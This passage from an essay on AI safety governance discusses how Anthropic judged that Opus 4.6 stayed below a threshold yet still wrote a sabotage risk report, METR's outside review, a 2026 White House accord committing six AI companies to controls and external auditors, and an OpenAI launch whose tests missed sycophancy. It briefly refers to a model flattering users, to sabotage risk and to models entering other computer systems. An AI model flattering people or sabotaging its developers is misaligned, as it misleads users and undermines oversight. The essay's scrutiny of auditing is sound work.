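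The hardest objection is that if neither saturated tests nor impressions are enough, a company may have no way to show that a powerful model is safe. Some people would accept that conclusion and delay the release. Anthropic took a less drastic course with Opus 4.6. It said that it was in a "gray zone" and that the model did not cross the threshold, but it still prepared the sabotage risk report that its policy would have required if the model had crossed it. This made its compliance with the policy depend less on whether 16 people were right. This is only a partial answer, because the sabotage report also contains judgements, and a company may be less willing to act as if a threshold has been crossed when that means withholding a product rather than writing a report.

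### What will outside auditors examine?

Outsiders can find mistakes that a company misses or has little reason to look for. METR learned about the missing survey answer because it had asked Anthropic for details that weren't public. But Anthropic chose to share them, and it could also have vetoed publication of the review. It didn't veto the review or remove anything from it, and METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but hadn't.

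Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company (SpaceX in the White House's list) agreed to hire outside auditors in a two-page accord they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. These controls cover risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and should also ensure that models don't get into other people's computer systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator also assesses whether they work, and a board committee receives the reports.

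On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Their board committees will aim to meet by the same January date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

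"Monitoring model safety" could mean much more than assessing whether a company's controls work. The published commitments don't appear to specify which of these the auditors will do, what evidence they can demand, or whether the public will see their findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks in her subtitle who audits the auditors. Her firm sells this kind of service and could gain from stricter rules for auditors, but the question is fair, particularly if each company chooses and pays its own auditor.

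An auditor who only checked controls might have approved both of the decisions described above. In April 2025 OpenAI ran its fixed tests, safety tests, A/B test and vibe checks, and each worked roughly as intended. But no test measured sycophancy, and nothing obliged anyone to investigate the testers' complaint. Similarly, an auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic surveyed its staff without noticing that the lowest possible answer was "below 50%". To catch such problems, auditors would need to read the survey questions and original answers, see testers' pre-launch objections, and ask whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion.
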